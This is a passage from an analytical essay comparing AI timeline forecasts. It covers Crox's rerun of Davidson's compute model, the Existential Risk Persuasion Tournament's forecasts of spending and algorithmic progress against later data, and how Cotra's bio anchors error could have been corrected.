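Crox's main project was to rerun Davidson's model with newer numbers. The interactive version, with its original settings, has AI able to automate the whole economy in about 2040, a little before Davidson's median of 2043. Crox made two changes:

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Higher estimate of what AI could already automate | 2032 |
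| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Average of three scenarios | About 2030 |

Crox first raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5× a year to about 12×, because in Epoch's data training compute grew 4–5× a year and efficiency 3×. This change alone brought the forecast date forward by more than five years. Davidson's model calculates software progress from the growth of research effort, raised to the power 1.25, so Crox had to pick a growth rate for research effort that would reproduce Epoch's 3×. He chose 2.4× a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

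The second change was Crox's judgement that the best AI systems of late 2024 could readily automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, with 1% to 10% as a reasonable range. He had some evidence, since in METR's tests of research engineering those systems scored about as well as human experts given four hours. But he admitted that the percentage was hard to ground in data, and said that using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the results substantially.

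The percentage determines where today's systems are on Davidson's scale. Crox put them at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. If that is enough for 2.5% automation, and if Davidson is right about how much more compute it takes to go from automating the first few tasks to automating all of them, full automation needs about 2 × 10^32, whereas Davidson had assumed 10^36. This judgement about current systems therefore cut the requirement 5,000-fold, and on its own it moved the forecast date further than all of Epoch's data did.

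For the forecast in the last row, Crox also assumed that funding would become scarce as the cost of training clusters approached a trillion dollars, so he slowed the growth of compute in two of his three scenarios. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation at the end of 2026, the central one in 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one in 2035.

Davidson's model gives late 2034 with Epoch's numbers alone. Adding Crox's view of what AI could already do in 2024 brings the date forward to 2030. Alexander leaves out Crox's view when he summarises the rerun as Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers.

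It is also odd that Crox's baseline for Davidson is 2.5× a year while Alexander's is 3.6×. Crox took his from the settings of the interactive model, which has three growth rates for physical computation:

- the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year
- the share of chips used to train AI grows 55%
- world output grows 3%

Together these give 1.9×. The software setting contributes a factor of about 1.2, and slow hardware improvement brings the total to roughly 2.5×. Alexander's 3.6× is the growth of AI spending multiplied by the fall in the price of computation. Both baselines assume software improves by 1.2× to 1.3×, so nearly all of the difference comes from physical compute. The higher figure probably reflects the steep rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, since her projections for later years also give about 2.5×. Both figures were far below what Epoch measured.

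A few of Crox's predictions can now be checked. In his central scenario, the revenue of the leading AI companies would rise 3× to 10× by the end of 2025. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose about 4.8× that year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The aggressive scenario no longer looks plausible, because in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

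### The tournament's forecasts of inputs

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts each came from one researcher. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides a larger test. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks worked in teams, wrote out their arguments and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar used the superforecasters' predictions in Cotra's model. Three of the tournament's questions were about inputs: the computing cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of computation, and how efficiently developers could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy.

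Hadshar converted the answers into growth rates and ran them through Epoch's Direct Approach model:

| | Epoch's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5× | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Results vary slightly between runs of the model, so Hadshar averaged five runs. Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 90% intervals, which makes the lack of overlap on spending more striking. Spending also moved the date more than any other input. In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' inputs had an even larger effect and gave a median of about 2090.

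The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that TAI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, would arrive by 2070. Epoch's model gave 53% when run with the superforecasters' inputs.

Most of the inputs have aged badly. The figures for Cotra and the superforecasters below come from Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and the last column uses Epoch's later estimates:

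| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | Around $1 billion in 2025 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 months |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 7–8 months |

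The $1 billion is a rough estimate from multiplying the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch attributes to Grok 4 by the cost of renting chips, about $2 million per 10^24 FLOP. Even if it is off by a factor of two or three, the superforecasters' forecast was still too low. If $35 million doubles every 8.4 years, the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million.

Comparing rates is less fair than comparing levels, because the later data covers only a few years of a boom. Cotra's rates were meant to hold from 2025 onwards, and the superforecasters' rates for spending and prices from 2024 to 2050. Spending can't double every seven months for long. But for its average growth to slow to one doubling every 8.4 years, spending would have to stop growing almost at once and then fall.

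Two of the superforecasters' forecasts were already wrong in 2023. Epoch's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run to date had passed their figure for the end of 2024, and a dollar bought more computation than the top of their 90% range. Cotra's 2025 forecast of computation per dollar was also too low, but closer. This is partly because the tournament asked for a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get.

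The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress better than Cotra did. They were asked about image recognition and mostly extended the trend without slowing it. Their forecasts were still about half the later rate or less, because the question, like Cotra's main source, was about the wrong task.

The written arguments help explain why the spending forecasts failed. One team noted that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed at around $10 million for years, and that PaLM had cost about as much as AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017. Another calculated that if the 2018 trend had continued, the largest run of 2021 would have cost at least $200 million, whereas GPT-3 had cost less than $5 million. Both arguments were reasonable readings of the data, but they depended on including DeepMind's game-playing systems in the trend. The volunteers who founded Epoch had argued earlier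 that year that one of these, AlphaGo Zero, was an outlier. Without those systems, the same data show spending rising quickly.

Other arguments were weaker. One team expected a shortage of text to keep models small, and thought GPT-4 would be little larger than Chinchilla. Some forecasters suspected that companies had been showing off and would start acting more sensibly. GPT-4 came out less than five months after the tournament closed, and Epoch estimates that it used roughly 70 times the training compute of GPT-3.

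According to Hadshar, forecasters split mainly between those who applied a modest multiplier to the cost of existing projects and a minority who followed Cotra in expecting fast growth. The minority's forecasts were closer to what happened.

### Did judgement do better?

The tournament also asked what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the official score for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Across three language benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%.

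Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. This is the best evidence in the record for the discipline argument, though many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events such as nuclear attacks, where simple rules do well. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

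A different group did much better over one year. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about what would happen in 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
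| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Cotra took part and came third. Most respondents were early in their careers and thought AI would advance quickly. Half expected HLMI in 2030 or earlier. Most seem to have started from recent trends and adjusted them, and Epoch AI suggests that the large error on Cybench came partly from respondents who didn't extrapolate. So the survey tested the judgement of informed people who had measurements available.

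Revenue is the quantity in the survey closest to an input, because it pays for chips, but extrapolating it would still have given too low a forecast. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, growth of 3× a year, the top of the range many respondents used, leads to only $19 billion.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better or worse on these questions than people who expected it later. The two groups didn't disagree about next year's scores, so those scores couldn't show which group was right about HLMI.

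If today's median forecasts for AGI, which fall in the 2030s, are about right, then at the end of 2022 Metaculus (2039) and Samotsvety (2043) were closer than Cotra's model (2052), and the AI researchers surveyed that year (2059) were further away. Cotra's own median, which she had moved to 2040 that August, was also closer than her model's. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* defends Yudkowsky, whose expectation of AGI well before 2050 has held up better than Cotra's long mathematical report. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come earlier because either deep learning would pay off soon or researchers would look for another approach and find it. Alexander agrees that this reasoning was sound.

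One person being right about the direction of one forecast is weak evidence for a method, particularly when the event hasn't happened. It still counts against the claim that tying a forecast to inputs reliably beats judgement. The superforecasters' record on spending, however, supports that claim, since they also relied on judgement and did far worse than Cotra's spreadsheet.

### The value of a late correction

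Cotra's mistake on algorithms took about two years to show up. In 2022 Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, and that December Epoch published a halving time of about nine months. If the corrected date of 2031 is roughly right, a planner who noticed in 2022 still had more than eight years to prepare. The same correction would have been nearly useless to a planner if the data had arrived in 2029.

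The error's effects in the meantime are harder to determine. The LessWrong essay says that the report probably worsened the decisions of people working on AI risk, but doesn't name a decision. The error probably did Open Philanthropy little harm, since even the uncorrected model gave a probability of about 15% by 2036, enough for the foundation to keep treating AI as urgent. It would have done much more harm to a reader who planned around the median of 2052.

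The forecast was also too narrow, which could have been fixed without new data. Her model gave about a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, roughly the median year in the corrected calculation. Hobbhahn objected that her model treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as single numbers when they were uncertain and could change. In the simplified model, yearly efficiency gains of 1.3×, 1.7× and 3× give dates of 2040, 2036 and 2032. Spreading some probability over all three would have put noticeably more weight on the early 2030s.

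Cotra published her spreadsheet, so anyone could have entered a faster rate in 2020 and seen the date move by most of a decade. But they would have had little reason then to choose 3× over 1.3×.
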